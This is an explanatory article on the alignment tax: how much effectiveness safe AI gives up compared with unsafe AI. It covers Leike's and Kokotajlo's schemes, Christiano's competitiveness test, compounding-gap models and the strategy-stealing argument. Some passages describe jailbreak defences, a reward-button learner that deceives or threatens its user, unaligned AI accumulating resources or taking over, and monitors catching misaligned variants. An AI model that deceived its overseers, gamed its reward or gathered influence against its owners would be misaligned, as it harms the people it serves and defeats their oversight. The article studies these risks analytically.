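# The capability cost of alignment: how effective safe AI must be compared with unsafe AI

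## What alignment can cost and how the cost is counted

Alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system try to do what its users or developers want. This work takes money and time, and it may make the system worse at some tasks than an unaligned system built with the same technology. Researchers call these losses the alignment tax, or sometimes the safety tax. If aligned systems are much weaker or more expensive than unaligned ones, companies and governments have a reason to use the unaligned kind, and those that refuse may lose ground to competitors. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed counting an alignment method as successful only if it produces safe systems that are nearly as effective as unsafe ones. A safe system here is one that is aligned and also leaves people in control of whatever it gains.

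### Where safety costs arise in building a model

Most measurements of the tax come from large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build these models. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they have the model predict this text piece by piece, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Each wrong prediction is used to slightly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. The result is a pretrained model, or base model. It has broad knowledge, but it only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions.

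Post-training turns the base model into one people can use. Developers give it examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then reward some of its outputs and penalise others (reinforcement learning). The rewards may come from human ratings or from automatic checks of answers in mathematics and code. Most safety training happens during post-training, mixed in with training that makes the model more useful. Developers then combine the model with other software, such as filters that block harmful requests or answers, release the combined system as a product, and monitor how people use it.

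Making a model safe can use resources or reduce the model's abilities at each of these stages. Removing dangerous material from the training text takes labour and may also remove some harmless knowledge from the model. During pre-training, developers can mix in synthetic text about AI that behaves well. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this method and reported a marginal effect on general abilities, with no need for new algorithms. In post-training, developers pay people to write and rate answers, and they use researchers' time and a moderate amount of computing. The model may also lose some skill, because the new training alters the weights that hold what it learned before.

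Safeguards that run on every request make a model slower, more expensive to run or less useful. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compared defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, and found that they differed widely in safety, quality and expense. Simple rule-based filters reduced speed and quality only slightly. Methods that alter a request and run it several times, such as SmoothLLM, worked well against some advanced attacks but added a lot of delay and computing. The most cautious methods, in which a model first checks the request for danger, blocked more attacks but also refused harmless requests. Since no single safeguard is reliable, developers combine several, which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls defence-in-depth, and each layer adds its own drawbacks.

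A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it, but the cost of running a filter grows with use. Expensive safety training can therefore cost very little per customer if the model has many users. A filter can become a large expense at a billion requests a day, even if it costs little per request.

### The alignment tax and its limits

The Alignment Forum, a website for research discussion, defines the alignment tax as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, relative to the cost of an unaligned alternative. This cost includes money, extra working time, extra computing and lower performance. At one limit, "No Tax", the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the other, "Max Tax", aligning the system destroys all of its performance, which leaves a choice between unaligned AI and no AI. The true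 figure probably lies in between, but it can also be negative, because some post-training makes a model both safer and better at its tasks.

The idea goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) compared two imagined projects with the same ideas and computing power, both trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with abilities as broad as a person's. One project takes every shortcut, while the other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have a better than 25 percent chance of producing an aligned system. He claimed that the careful project would normally need at least 50 percent more time or two more years, whichever is less. If the careless project took two years, the careful one would therefore take at least three, and if the careless one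 took ten, the careful one would take at least twelve.

The extra time would go into tools for inspecting the system, longer tests, slower approval of changes, and human checks on important steps, which limit how fast the system can work. The careful team would also have to forgo shortcuts, such as using a huge neural network for a component that somebody needs to understand. Yudkowsky supported the 50 percent figure mainly by analogy with other engineering, such as space probes, hospital equipment, and NASA software that cost 100 times as much per line as ordinary code. The comparisons are reasonable, but none of them is based on measurements of AI, so the figure is best read as a planning assumption.

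Christiano popularized the term *alignment tax*. The earliest use Wiktionary records is from an August 2019 talk in which he credited Yudkowsky with the idea and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". *AI alignment landscape* (Christiano, 2019) places the tax within a broader breakdown of what it would take for AI to go well. Alignment researcher Rohin Shah noted in a comment on that post that the tax belongs only to the alignment part of this breakdown. Making AI competent and coping with its effects on society are separate problems, and Shah expected coping with those effects to need extra work.

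Christiano distinguishes between paying the tax and reducing it. Paying it, as the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry explains, means persuading individual developers to bear the cost or helping groups of them coordinate to bear it together. A rule that binds every developer removes the disadvantage of being the only one to use a safeguard, though it doesn't reduce the tax itself. Reducing the tax takes research, either to improve easily aligned kinds of AI until they rival the rest or to find ways to align the kinds developers already use. *Alignment Pretraining* points out that the difficulty of fitting such a method into an existing training process is also a cost, which test scores don't measure. Developers are more likely to adopt a method that fits in easily.

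### Three taxes and three kinds of competitiveness

Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, wrote *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* in the early days of ChatGPT. It classifies the taxes by what the developer gives up. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do, compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and money spent aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

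Leike put rough numbers on the last two, using InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model with extra training to follow instructions. Developing it cost perhaps 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3, and most of that cost would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. The alignment work took about nine months the first time and about three once the team could reuse data and code. Leike warned against expecting the delay to keep shrinking, because at some point more capable models will need different techniques, especially for tasks that people struggle to evaluate. Leike's figure of three months does not refute Yudkowsky's 50 percent either, because Yudkowsky was thinking of a machine with very advanced abilities, while Leike was thinking of a chatbot whose answers people could still grade.

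Leike proposed converting the performance tax into money by measuring how much more computing the aligned model needs, at the time of use, to match the baseline's performance. The tax is that increase as a percentage. A model that always has to produce two answers and keep the better one uses twice the computing, so its tax is 100 percent. For a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike gives the tax as 40 percent, but it should be 30 percent because the first of the four answers was necessary anyway.

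Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had earlier divided the same ground from the point of view of a contest between systems. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its competitors, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build or operate, and date-competitive if its developers can create it as soon as the others or not much later. The two lists mostly line up:

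| Effect of making the system safe | Leike | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| It does tasks less well | Performance tax | Performance |
| It costs more to build | Development tax | Cost |
| It costs more to run | Performance tax, if the extra computing makes up for a lower score | Cost |
| It arrives later | Time-to-deployment tax | Date |

Leike's and Kokotajlo's schemes treat running costs differently. A filter that checks every answer makes the product more expensive without necessarily changing its score. This fits directly into Kokotajlo's cost category but does not clearly fit anywhere in Leike's scheme. The two also measure time differently. Leike starts counting when the pretrained model exists, while Kokotajlo compares the dates when systems arrive, which would include any years spent inventing a design that is easier to align.

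The two lists differ more in their baselines. Leike's taxes are measured against an unaligned version of the same model, while competitiveness is measured against whatever rivals have. A company with a year's lead can therefore accept a six-month delay and still be first, while a company that has no alignment tax can still lose because its models are worse.

### One model, several taxes

An invented example shows how hard it is to put all this into one number. Suppose a company has an unsafe and a safe version of the same model. The unsafe version solves 900 out of 1,000 tasks and the safe one solves 873, which is 3 percent fewer. Each attempt at a task costs $1.00 with the unsafe version and $1.10 with the safe one. The safe version also ships two months later.

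The cost per solved task is $1.11 for the unsafe version and $1.26 for the safe one, a tax of about 13 percent. Leike's conversion gives a different figure. If the safe version gets back to 900 by making a second attempt at a fifth of the tasks, its cost per task rises from $1.10 to $1.32, which is 32 percent above the unsafe version's. If the safe version can't solve the missing tasks however often it tries, the conversion gives no figure. A hospital might care mostly about failures, which rise from 100 to 127, an increase of 27 percent. None of these figures includes the two months.

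How much the two-month delay matters depends on the kind of contest. Kokotajlo sketched three kinds as illustrations, without calling them likely. In the first, an AI system that reaches a certain level improves so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage. Timing matters so much that a system twice as capable at half the price loses if it arrives 100 days late. The company's two-month delay could lose it the contest, and the 3 percent and the 10 percent would hardly matter. In the second, AI agents take over more and more of the economy across several decades. The delay becomes irrelevant, but the higher cost per solved task is a disadvantage in every sale for as long as it lasts. In the third, powerful factions manoeuvre against each other for almost a decade and the cleverest strategy wins. The 3 percent would matter most here, because leaders would want the best AI advisers at almost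 any price.

Leike similarly argued that in ordinary business, even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive where customers can switch easily. Such a tax matters much less for AI systems that do alignment research, since they have no customers to lose. If that research would cost 1 percent of a new model's development budget before tax, a tax of 1,000 percent would raise it to only 11 percent. This holds only if the tax does not compound from one generation of models to the next. Delay is the more serious problem in this case, because if alignment research fell behind, developers would have to slow down or pause together, which Leike thought would be very difficult to coordinate.

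### The choice of comparison

The example compared the safe model with its unsafe version, but researchers choose different baselines. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the pretrained model's score minus the score of the model after safety training. This is simple to compute, but a pretrained model lacks training in answering questions as well as safety training. If the company's pretrained model solves only 500 of the 1,000 tasks, the tax on the safe version is 500 − 873 = −373, a large bonus, even though customers could have had a model that solved 900. Leike reported a similar real case, in which people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the base GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when the base model was given a few worked examples. Leike added that the result did not account for content restrictions, which may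 carry their own tax.

Comparing a safe model with a "helpful-only" model, which has had post-training to make it useful but none to make it refuse, comes much closer to isolating what the safety training took away. OpenAI's researchers made a helpful-only model from GPT-4o for *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study of how bad behaviour spreads in a model after narrow training. They left safety-related requests and refusals out of its training examples and then trained it to answer every query.

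Some definitions assume that alignment reduces performance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as safety fine-tuning that "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. This definition rules out a negative tax. It also excludes the company's extra ten cents and two months, which are not losses of performance.

The level of safety matters as much as the baseline. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) first sets a target, which consists of a safety test and the highest tolerable failure rate on it. The "alignment burden" is the amount of a given resource, such as training data or compute, that a given method needs to bring a given starting model to that target. The alignment tax is the capability lost in the process, measured either in points on a fixed set of tests or as the amount of training compute equivalent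 to the loss. By this standard, the 27 lost tasks mean little until the company reports how much safety improved. If dangerous answers fell from one in ten to one in a thousand, many buyers would consider the loss small. Reaching one in a million might mean losing far more than 27 tasks, or the method might never get there.

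## The proposed test: safe AI nearly as effective as unsafe AI

Judging whether a measured tax of 3 or 30 percent is worrying requires a standard. Christiano proposed one in *Scalable AI control*, a post from his blog that the explanatory website Arbital also carried. He set out to minimise the gap between how well AI systems can serve human values and how well they can pursue other values. If an AI could earn a fortune for its own ends but only half a fortune for its owner, the gap would be large, even if half a fortune was far more than any human employee could earn. An alignment method passes Christiano's competitiveness test if it leaves almost no gap.

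Safe AI could be less effective than unsafe AI because developers may become very good at building systems that pursue simple goals, such as a reward signal, while human values don't fit that form. The most effective systems would then pursue a stand-in for what people want. For example, an AI that maximises a company's recorded profit could be excellent at its job and still work against the company's owners wherever the record and their interests differ. An AI that served the owners' actual interests might be slower or weaker, because nobody knows how to write those interests down as a simple target.

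### The benchmark and its aligned counterpart

In *Scalable AI control*, a set of slides with the same title as the post, Christiano (2017) turned this goal into a comparison of two systems. One is a "benchmark AI", a possibly unsafe system that developers could build from certain ingredients, such as a learning algorithm and a lot of computing power. The other is its "aligned analog", which uses the same ingredients. The analog must be aligned and nearly as efficient as the benchmark, and must remain so as the ingredients improve. Each benchmark poses its own problem, so a method that works for one may be useless for another.

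The slides work through model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, without building a model of its surroundings. The algorithm can pursue any reward, but developers still need one that reflects what people want. Christiano's plan was to have an expert first train a weak agent. The expert and agent then work together, thinking for longer to find better decisions than the agent would make alone, and those decisions guide the next round of training. The developers repeat this until the agent is strong. The plan works only if, in every round, the expert and agent working together with extra time outperform the agent alone and remain aligned. Christiano listed this among the problems still to solve.

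According to the slides, Christiano started from a benchmark because he wanted aligned versions of "whatever AI systems actually work", since alignment researchers don't decide which technology wins. If they can't produce those versions, society has a legal and political problem, and its difficulty depends on how close the researchers came.

Christiano wants the aligned version to come this close partly because people can judge near-equality more reliably than they can judge "good enough". A method that forbids developers to use some powerful technique is plainly not competitive in general, but nobody can say in advance whether the ban will reduce effectiveness by 5 percent or 95 percent. Researchers who allow a moderate loss can easily persuade themselves that their method's loss will be moderate. This is a good reason to use the test to choose research projects, but it does not show that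 a method that fails the test would lead to disaster.

The benchmark is also hard to measure against because it is the best unsafe system anyone could build, and perhaps nobody has built it. A helpful-only model is a rough substitute, but its developers did not train it to gain as much money or power as possible, so it may be weaker than the true benchmark in the respects Christiano cares about.

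### Methods that stop working as AI improves

Christiano calls a method scalable if it works just as well or better when AI becomes more capable. Many methods look fine only because current systems are weak. Another of his posts, *A possible stance for AI control research* on Arbital, gives the example of relying on users to understand what an agent did and give it reliable feedback. This becomes less dependable as the agent's work gets harder to follow.

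A simple version of that method gives the user a button that controls the reward of a reinforcement learner. The user asks for something, the learner tries, and the user presses the button if the result is good. In the Arbital post on scalable control, Christiano called this a fine approach for the systems of the time, though they were not clever enough to make it worthwhile. With a more capable learner, it goes wrong in two ways. A learner that plans parties better than its user will produce plans that look good to the user but may not lead to good parties. Training also favours anything that gets the button pressed, which can include deceiving or threatening the user.

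The same learner would not have this handicap when working for itself. If its income depended on party planning, it could use all its skill to throw the most profitable party, and it could get steadily better at protecting its own hardware. Its ability to serve other ends would therefore grow faster than its ability to serve the user, and the test is meant to detect this gap.

Copying human drivers fails because it becomes less competitive as learning algorithms improve, whereas the button method becomes less safe. Engineers could record an expert's sensor readings and actions, train a model to predict what the expert would do, and have the car do the same. Christiano assumed for the sake of argument that this car would drive acceptably, but it would never drive much better than a person, however good the learning algorithm became. Humans take hundreds of milliseconds to respond to brake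 lights, and a faithful copy would include that delay. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels nine metres in 0.3 seconds. A system trained to arrive quickly and smoothly without crashing need not reproduce this delay, so better learning algorithms widen its lead over the copy.

AI can improve in different ways, so a method can only be scalable with respect to a particular kind of progress. Christiano first asked about foreseeable kinds, such as faster computers, better optimisation and richer models. For systems trained on explicit feedback, researchers can take this progress to its limit by imagining a system that always chooses the output with the highest possible reward. If the method would be dangerous with that system, it relies on the system's capabilities being limited.

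Christiano guessed that doing nothing special would be enough, because developers would learn to make AI do what they want by the time they could make it do anything at all. These imagined systems were therefore not forecasts. He compared himself to a car company engineer working on safety features for a future model, who has to imagine crashes even while expecting the finished car to be reasonably safe.

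The test allows some extra work. In Christiano's view, a method that made future systems 1 percent harder to deploy would be great, and so would one that needed a fixed amount of work for each new problem. Elsewhere he specified that the share of resources that goes to alignment should fall towards zero as systems become more powerful. He objected to methods that need unknown future discoveries, or extra work that is large compared with all other AI research. In 2019 he told the research group AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, that even a proof that no perfectly scalable method exists would not be "necessarily that damning". He would then want to know how large the remaining gap was, since a method might still work nearly all the time.

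### Why money and influence serve as the yardstick

Systems with different goals are difficult to compare if some goals are harder to achieve than others. An AI meant to cover land with solar panels could succeed completely while an AI meant to help a country's people live well was still working out what living well means. This would show only that the first goal is simpler, which no alignment method could change.

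Christiano's solution is to compare the systems on subgoals they share. Agents with widely different goals can arrive at very similar strategies. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* illustrates this with chess engines, where two very powerful engines are more likely to solve a problem in the same way. Both imagined systems need money, energy and computing power, and both do better if they can produce things cheaply, protect themselves from interference and influence the laws that apply to them. Researchers can therefore ask each system to earn money or win a vote, and compare the results in the same units whatever the systems would do with their gains.

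The yardstick also makes the test fairer to aligned systems, which only have to gain as much flexible influence as unaligned ones. Flexible influence is money, power and anything else that people can later use for whatever they decide they want. Aligned systems do not have to fulfil human values as completely as another system fulfils a simple goal. In most of the catastrophes that concern Christiano, AI fails to gain this influence on people's behalf, so he thought that closing the gap for shared subgoals alone would be pretty good news. Whether people with equally effective AI would keep their share of influence is a separate question, which depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption.

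Many published measurements of the alignment tax fit this test poorly. A 3 percent drop on a mathematics exam matters here only if it loses the owner customers, contracts or votes, and it may lose none. A model could also keep its exam scores but become much less effective at gaining influence if its safety training stopped it from bluffing in negotiations. The test is also incomplete, because a system that was excellent at gaining influence would pass even if it was little use in helping people decide what to do with that influence.

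### Efficiency and safety as two numbers

Christiano described the choice between safe and unsafe systems with a simple model in Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*. The model rates each system on efficiency and safety. Efficiency is the cost of the cheapest system that can do the same task, divided by the cost of the system being rated. If the cheapest system costs $9 per task, a system that costs $10 has an efficiency of 90 percent. Safety is the fraction of the system's output that the user can expect to keep, with the rest going to other ends.

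A system's efficiency can fall even when the system stays the same, because efficiency is measured against the available alternatives. Suppose an AI does a task for $9 and a human check adds $1. The checked system is 90 percent efficient. If progress then cuts the cost of the AI's part to 10 cents while the check still costs $1, efficiency falls to 0.10/1.10, or about 9 percent. Christiano concluded that in the long run efficient systems must need almost no human labour. For the same reason, passing the test once does not guarantee that a developer will pass it later.

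A safety of 0.95 can mean that the system diverts a steady 5 percent of what it produces, or that it has a 5 percent chance of taking everything. Christiano noted that many futurists expect systems to be either almost completely safe or not safe at all, and the model allows for this by treating safety as an expected value. A steady loss might show up in the accounts. With a 5 percent chance of total loss, 19 out of 20 users would see nothing wrong, but if all users ran copies of the same system, they might all lose everything at once.

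In the model, output is proportional to efficiency, so what a user receives from each unit of resources is efficiency multiplied by safety. Take a safe system with an efficiency of 0.9 that leaks nothing, and a leaky system that is fully efficient but has a safety of 0.95:

- Safe system: 0.9 × 1 = 0.90
- Leaky system: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

The leaky system gives its user about 5.6 percent more, even after the leak. More generally, a user gains from a fully efficient leaky system whenever its safety is higher than the safe system's efficiency. A self-interested user will therefore accept larger leaks when safe systems are less efficient. If safe systems are 99 percent efficient, the user will accept only leaks of less than 1 percent, but if they are 10 percent efficient, the user does better with a system that diverts almost 90 percent of what it makes.

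So far nobody seems worse off, since users of the leaky system receive more than they would have otherwise. The harm appears in their share of the total. Suppose that there are many users with equal resources, that they reinvest everything they receive, and that the diverted output also gets reinvested, at full efficiency and without further leaks. After fourteen rounds, one user's share of all resources, as a multiple of the starting share, would be:

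| | Everyone else uses the safe system | Everyone else uses the leaky system |
|---|---|---|
| This user chooses the safe system | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| This user chooses the leaky system | 2.13 | 0.49 |

The leaky system is the better choice for this user whatever the others do. But when everyone chooses it, each user's share falls to 0.49, and slightly more than half of all resources serve ends that no user chose. If everyone had chosen the safe system, users would still hold everything, but each would have less than half as much as under the leaky system. The argument therefore matters most where shares decide the outcome, as in elections, wars and competition for land. Someone who cares only about having more goods would be less alarmed.

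Users may also choose an unsafe system for other reasons. Christiano mentions people who share its goals, or who value the spread of intelligence or complexity for its own sake. Someone who shares its goals might also pay others to use it. The model resembles the principal-agent problem in economics, in which an employer who cannot fully control an employee may get better work by giving them a larger share of the gains. Christiano thought the comparison useful for building intuition but warned against taking it too seriously or relying on conclusions that hold only in this model.

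### How a gap compounds

If unsafe systems are more efficient, money invested in them grows faster, and a small minority of users can end up with most of the world's resources. Suppose that investors put 1 percent of all resources into unsafe systems and 99 percent into safe ones. The safe investments grow by 4 percent a year, and everyone reinvests everything. The unsafe share then depends on how fast the unsafe investments grow:

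| Yearly growth of unsafe investments | Efficiency of safe systems | Unsafe share after 10 years | After 20 years | Time until the unsafe share is half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | 91% | 1.04% | 1.08% | about 1,200 years |
| 8% | 50% | 1.5% | 2.1% | about 120 years |
| 40% | 10% | 16% | 79% | about 15 years |

For the tenfold gap in the last row, the unsafe part grows to 0.01 × 1.4¹⁰ = 0.289 after ten years, and the safe part grows to 0.99 × 1.04¹⁰ = 1.465. The unsafe share is then 0.289 / (0.289 + 1.465), or about 16 percent. If the unsafe part grows at 4.4 percent instead, its share barely changes within a human lifetime, so a government would have plenty of time to notice and respond.

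Limiting the number of unsafe users helps little when the gap is large. If a treaty cut the starting unsafe share from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, that share would still reach half after about 31 years at the tenfold gap, some fifteen years later than without the cut. This is why Christiano thought large gaps would need tight controls, with hardly any exceptions.

His own estimate is that a tenfold gap in the current world would increase proportional influence 30- to 1,000-fold per decade. The lower number is based on average economic growth and the higher one on the returns on other investments. He did not show the calculation, but ten times a 4 percent yearly return is 40 percent, which multiplies an investment by 29 in ten years, and ten times a 10 percent return is 100 percent, which multiplies it by 1,024. These figures seem to leave out the growth of everybody else's resources. Including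 it lowers the increases to about 20-fold and 400-fold. This correction changes little, because a 400-fold increase would still raise a 1 percent share to about 80 percent within a decade.

The calculation makes some strong assumptions. It assumes that if a system is ten times as productive, its investments grow ten times as fast, which may not hold if growth also depends on land, factories or customers. It keeps the growth rates fixed, although an investor who already owns most of the economy may run out of equally good opportunities. It also assumes that nobody taxes, bans or seizes the unsafe investments. The unsafe share includes all resources in unsafe systems, even those their users still control. With a safety of 0.95, much of that growing share would at first belong to people who had taken a risk and got rich. The table is best read as showing what happens if nobody intervenes and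 the advantage lasts.

If AI sped up economic growth, the same percentage gap would be more dangerous because the unsafe share would grow faster. If safe AI made investments grow by 30 percent a year and unsafe AI by 33 percent, an unsafe share of 1 percent would reach half after about 200 years, compared with 1,200 at today's rates. With a tenfold gap, at 30 and 300 percent, it would take about four years.

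### How large a gap society could handle

The compounding stops if people agree not to use unsafe systems. Christiano thought that strong coordination could make up for weak alignment methods, and strong methods for weak coordination. If everyone kept to the agreement, the gap in effectiveness between safe and unsafe AI would not matter, but a larger gap gives people more reason to break the agreement and leaves less time to enforce it.

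He expected some informal help from AI researchers, who would generally be happier working on projects that benefit humanity. Unsafe projects would therefore find it a little harder to hire, and the best safe systems would be a little better. He thought this could make up for a small efficiency gap. For a modest gap, it might be enough for the most efficient countries to adopt rules that made unsafe projects slightly harder to run. But he would be surprised if international coordination could hold back unsafe systems many times more efficient than safe ones, and he pointed to the difficulty of nuclear disarmament.

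The model indicates roughly how strong such rules would need to be. In the earlier example, users received 0.90 from the safe system and 0.95 from the leaky one, so a tax of just over 5 percent on the leaky system's returns would make the safe system the better choice. If the safe system's efficiency were only 0.10, the tax would have to be almost 90 percent, and anyone who evaded it would be more than nine times as productive as those who complied. Many governments collect a 5 percent tax without much trouble, but a 90 percent tax encourages smuggling and emigration.

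Christiano thought there was a good chance that society could handle a 10 percent gap between safe and unsafe systems (safe systems 90 percent as efficient as unsafe ones), but that it was "pretty unlikely" to handle a tenfold gap (safe systems 10 percent as efficient). His claim that larger gaps are harder to handle rests on an argument that readers can check, but the two thresholds are guesses. He gave no data on how societies have coped with similar temptations, and his model doesn't show where between 10 percent and tenfold the danger begins. He acknowledged this kind of uncertainty in 2019, when he told AI Impacts, before estimating some other probabilities about AI risk, that his numbers were "very made up" and would be different if somebody asked him again.

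From these guesses he concluded that it is more valuable for research to raise the efficiency of safe systems from 10 to 90 percent than from 1 to 10 percent, or from 0.001 to 1 percent. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that society would cope with the gap 1 percent of the time if safe systems were 1 percent efficient, 10 percent of the time if they were 10 percent efficient, 80 percent of the time at 90 percent, and 90 percent of the time at full efficiency. Going from 1 to 10 percent efficiency then raises the chance of coping by 9 percentage points, and going from 10 to 90 raises it by 70. Going from 90 to 100 adds only 10 points, which is why Christiano did not think researchers needed to aim for perfection.

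This conclusion depends on how well society copes with gaps of different sizes. If governments could enforce almost any ban, researchers would do better to find a system that was safe, however much less effective it was, and rely on the law to keep unsafe AI out of use. If governments could enforce no bans, even the last 10 percent could be important. The conclusion also doesn't account for how hard each step is. Going from 10 to 90 percent might take far more work than going from 1 to 10, and then the easier step could be the better use of a researcher's time. Christiano's advice to aim high is sensible if one shares his view of politics and thinks safe AI can be made nearly as effective as unsafe AI.

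A very fast takeoff would change the calculation. In a postscript to the Arbital essay on technical and social approaches, Christiano considered AI that goes from unimportant to radically superhuman in days or weeks, while the rest of the world changes at its usual pace. The first project to build it might take over the world before anyone caught up. A project that needed one week with unsafe AI would need ten weeks with safe AI that was 10 percent as efficient. The delay would matter only if a rival was less than about nine weeks behind.

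Very inefficient safe systems would still be useless in that race. If the time needed is inversely proportional to efficiency, a safe system at 1 percent would need 100 weeks, and one at 0.001 percent would need about 1,900 years. Someone who expects such a takeoff should care most about getting from 0.001 to 10 percent, since 10 percent may be all a leading project needs. Christiano did not think this scenario very likely.

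Even without a sudden takeoff, safe AI would not need to be nearly as effective as unsafe AI if a cautious project had a large lead. The project could use safe but inefficient AI while its lead lasted, either indefinitely or until researchers found a method that was both safe and efficient. The outcome would then depend on the project staying ahead and having good intentions. Christiano was somewhat sceptical that an early AI project could take over the world, or that such a takeover would be desirable, though he allowed that unusual circumstances could make it plausible.

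## Whether equal effectiveness would preserve human influence

If safe AI becomes exactly as effective as unsafe AI, unsafe systems have no efficiency advantage to compound. But people keep their share of influence over the future only if equally effective AI also gives them equal influence. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) is named after this condition and defines it roughly as follows: whatever an unaligned AI does to shape the distant future, people with about the same resources can do something equivalent and gain about as much flexible influence.

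If people controlled 99 percent of the world's resources and unaligned AI controlled 1 percent, people could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the unaligned AI and each using aligned AI to copy its strategy. All hundred parties would then be in the same position and should expect the same influence, so people together should expect 99 percent of it. For example, if the unaligned AI makes money by trading shares, an aligned AI can make the same trades, and the profits go to its owner. Some strategies work better for the larger side. Favouring business partners who share one's values, for instance, helps a group with many like-minded partners more than a group with few.

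### From board games to coalitions

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about the board game Hex. Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, credit the proof to the mathematician John Nash. Two players take turns colouring hexagons. Red tries to connect the top of the board to the bottom, Blue tries to connect left to right, and a full board always has exactly one winner. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, then pretend to be the second player and follow that strategy. The extra hexagon can only help the first player, so both players would win, which is impossible. The second player therefore has no such strategy, and since Hex has no draws, the first player must have one.

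The proof works only if the game treats both players alike and an extra move never hurts. It fails for chess, where a player sometimes has to move even though every move makes their position worse. The proof shows that a winning strategy exists but does not identify it. Bodwin and Grossman studied two broad classes of games to which such arguments apply, one of which includes Hex. They proved that, in the worst cases, finding a winning first move is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

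Christiano uses the name "strategy-stealing" loosely, since the contest over the future has many players and no turns. He imagines the aligned AI running the same kind of search that the unaligned AI used to find its plan, rather than watching the unaligned AI and copying its moves. The argument needs safe AI to pass the competitiveness test first, because the existence of a good strategy is little use to people whose AI is worse at finding it.

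The argument about 99 groups comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, which considers games where players choose actions and then divide a fixed total, under rules that treat all players alike. If a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, and knows how the others will choose their actions, it can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k. For 99 players out of 100, k is 100, so the coalition can secure an expected share of at least 99 percent.

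To prove this, Taylor split the large coalition into k − 1 groups of the rival's size. Each group picks its actions at random, with the same probabilities as the rival. By symmetry, each group has the same expected share as the rival, so the rival can expect at most 1/k of the total. The groups choose independently, so the large coalition needs no more coordination or secrecy than its rival. Taylor considered this important because a large coalition is probably easier to spy on than a small one.

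The guarantee is weaker for small majorities. For example, five people might play a game in which each starts with a dollar and chooses red or blue. Those who chose the more popular colour pay their dollar, and the others divide the money. Two allies who choose different colours always come out ahead. The other three lose all their money if they choose the same colour, so the best they can do is split two to one. They then lose two dollars and win back $1.50, and their share of the money falls from 60 percent to 50 percent.

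Minorities have no useful guarantee. In a game that Taylor devised, the players who choose the most popular of, say, 100 options share the prize. A coalition of 51 percent can pick an option at random and have all its members choose it, and everyone else together can then expect at most 1 percent of the prize. The argument is therefore reassuring only if people with aligned AI start with most of the resources. Rohin Shah, commenting on Christiano's essay, said he mostly worried about a different situation, in which alignment fails and developers deploy unaligned AI anyway, and he expected that AI to get most of the resources.

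Taylor also pointed out that the right action in the real world depends on one's circumstances. A group that owns farmland can't repeat what an AI does with a chip factory. It has to copy the AI's way of using resources to gain more, and Taylor left open how to describe a strategy in such general terms.

### Failures of alignment

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail and considered failed AI alignment the most important. If every highly capable AI ended up wanting to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would help only people who wanted paperclips. Alignment research aims to remove this failure, and the competitiveness test measures how far it has succeeded.

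Companies and governments can cause a similar problem. If large organisations work better when they pursue measurable targets, values that are easy to measure have an advantage over others. Christiano was less worried about this, because he thought institutions were much weaker than the people in them. A company with 10,000 employees may be cleverer than any one person, but it uses most of its influence to pay wages and dividends. Bureaucracies can drift away from what anybody wants but are not very good at defending themselves.

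Values also change from one generation to the next. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had no reliable way to make later generations share them. Christiano called this the most obvious way strategy stealing has failed in the past, but he worried about it perhaps a tenth as much as about other changes in values. He was happy to let future generations decide, as earlier generations had let his. He was less comfortable with stranger changes, such as genetic engineering that altered what people want.

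### Goals that are easier to pursue

Even perfectly aligned AI may face rivals whose goals give them an advantage. AI systems with simple, explicit goals might agree on a precise compromise and act as one coalition, while people argue about who should control the gains they make together. Christiano thought people had reasonable ways to cope, such as dividing the gains fairly, or holding a lottery for control and negotiating beforehand what the winner may do.

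People also want things other than influence over the distant future. Suppose the unaligned AI invests all of its 1 percent in the future, while people invest a tenth of their 99 percent and spend the rest on living. The AI then makes about 9 percent of all investment. Christiano considered this a one-time advantage, because the tenth that people invest should grow as fast as the AI's investments. The majority could also recover some of the loss by taxing savings. His argument assumes that people keep reinvesting the returns on that tenth. If each generation spends part of them, the AI's share keeps rising.

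*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a related problem, in which variants of AI grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave a share for people, while misaligned ones leave nothing and so grow faster, even though they are no more capable. Monitors catch some of the misaligned variants and confiscate part of what they hold. The aligned population is stable only if the expected penalty (the chance of being caught multiplied by the fraction confiscated) is at least as large as the share that aligned variants leave for people.

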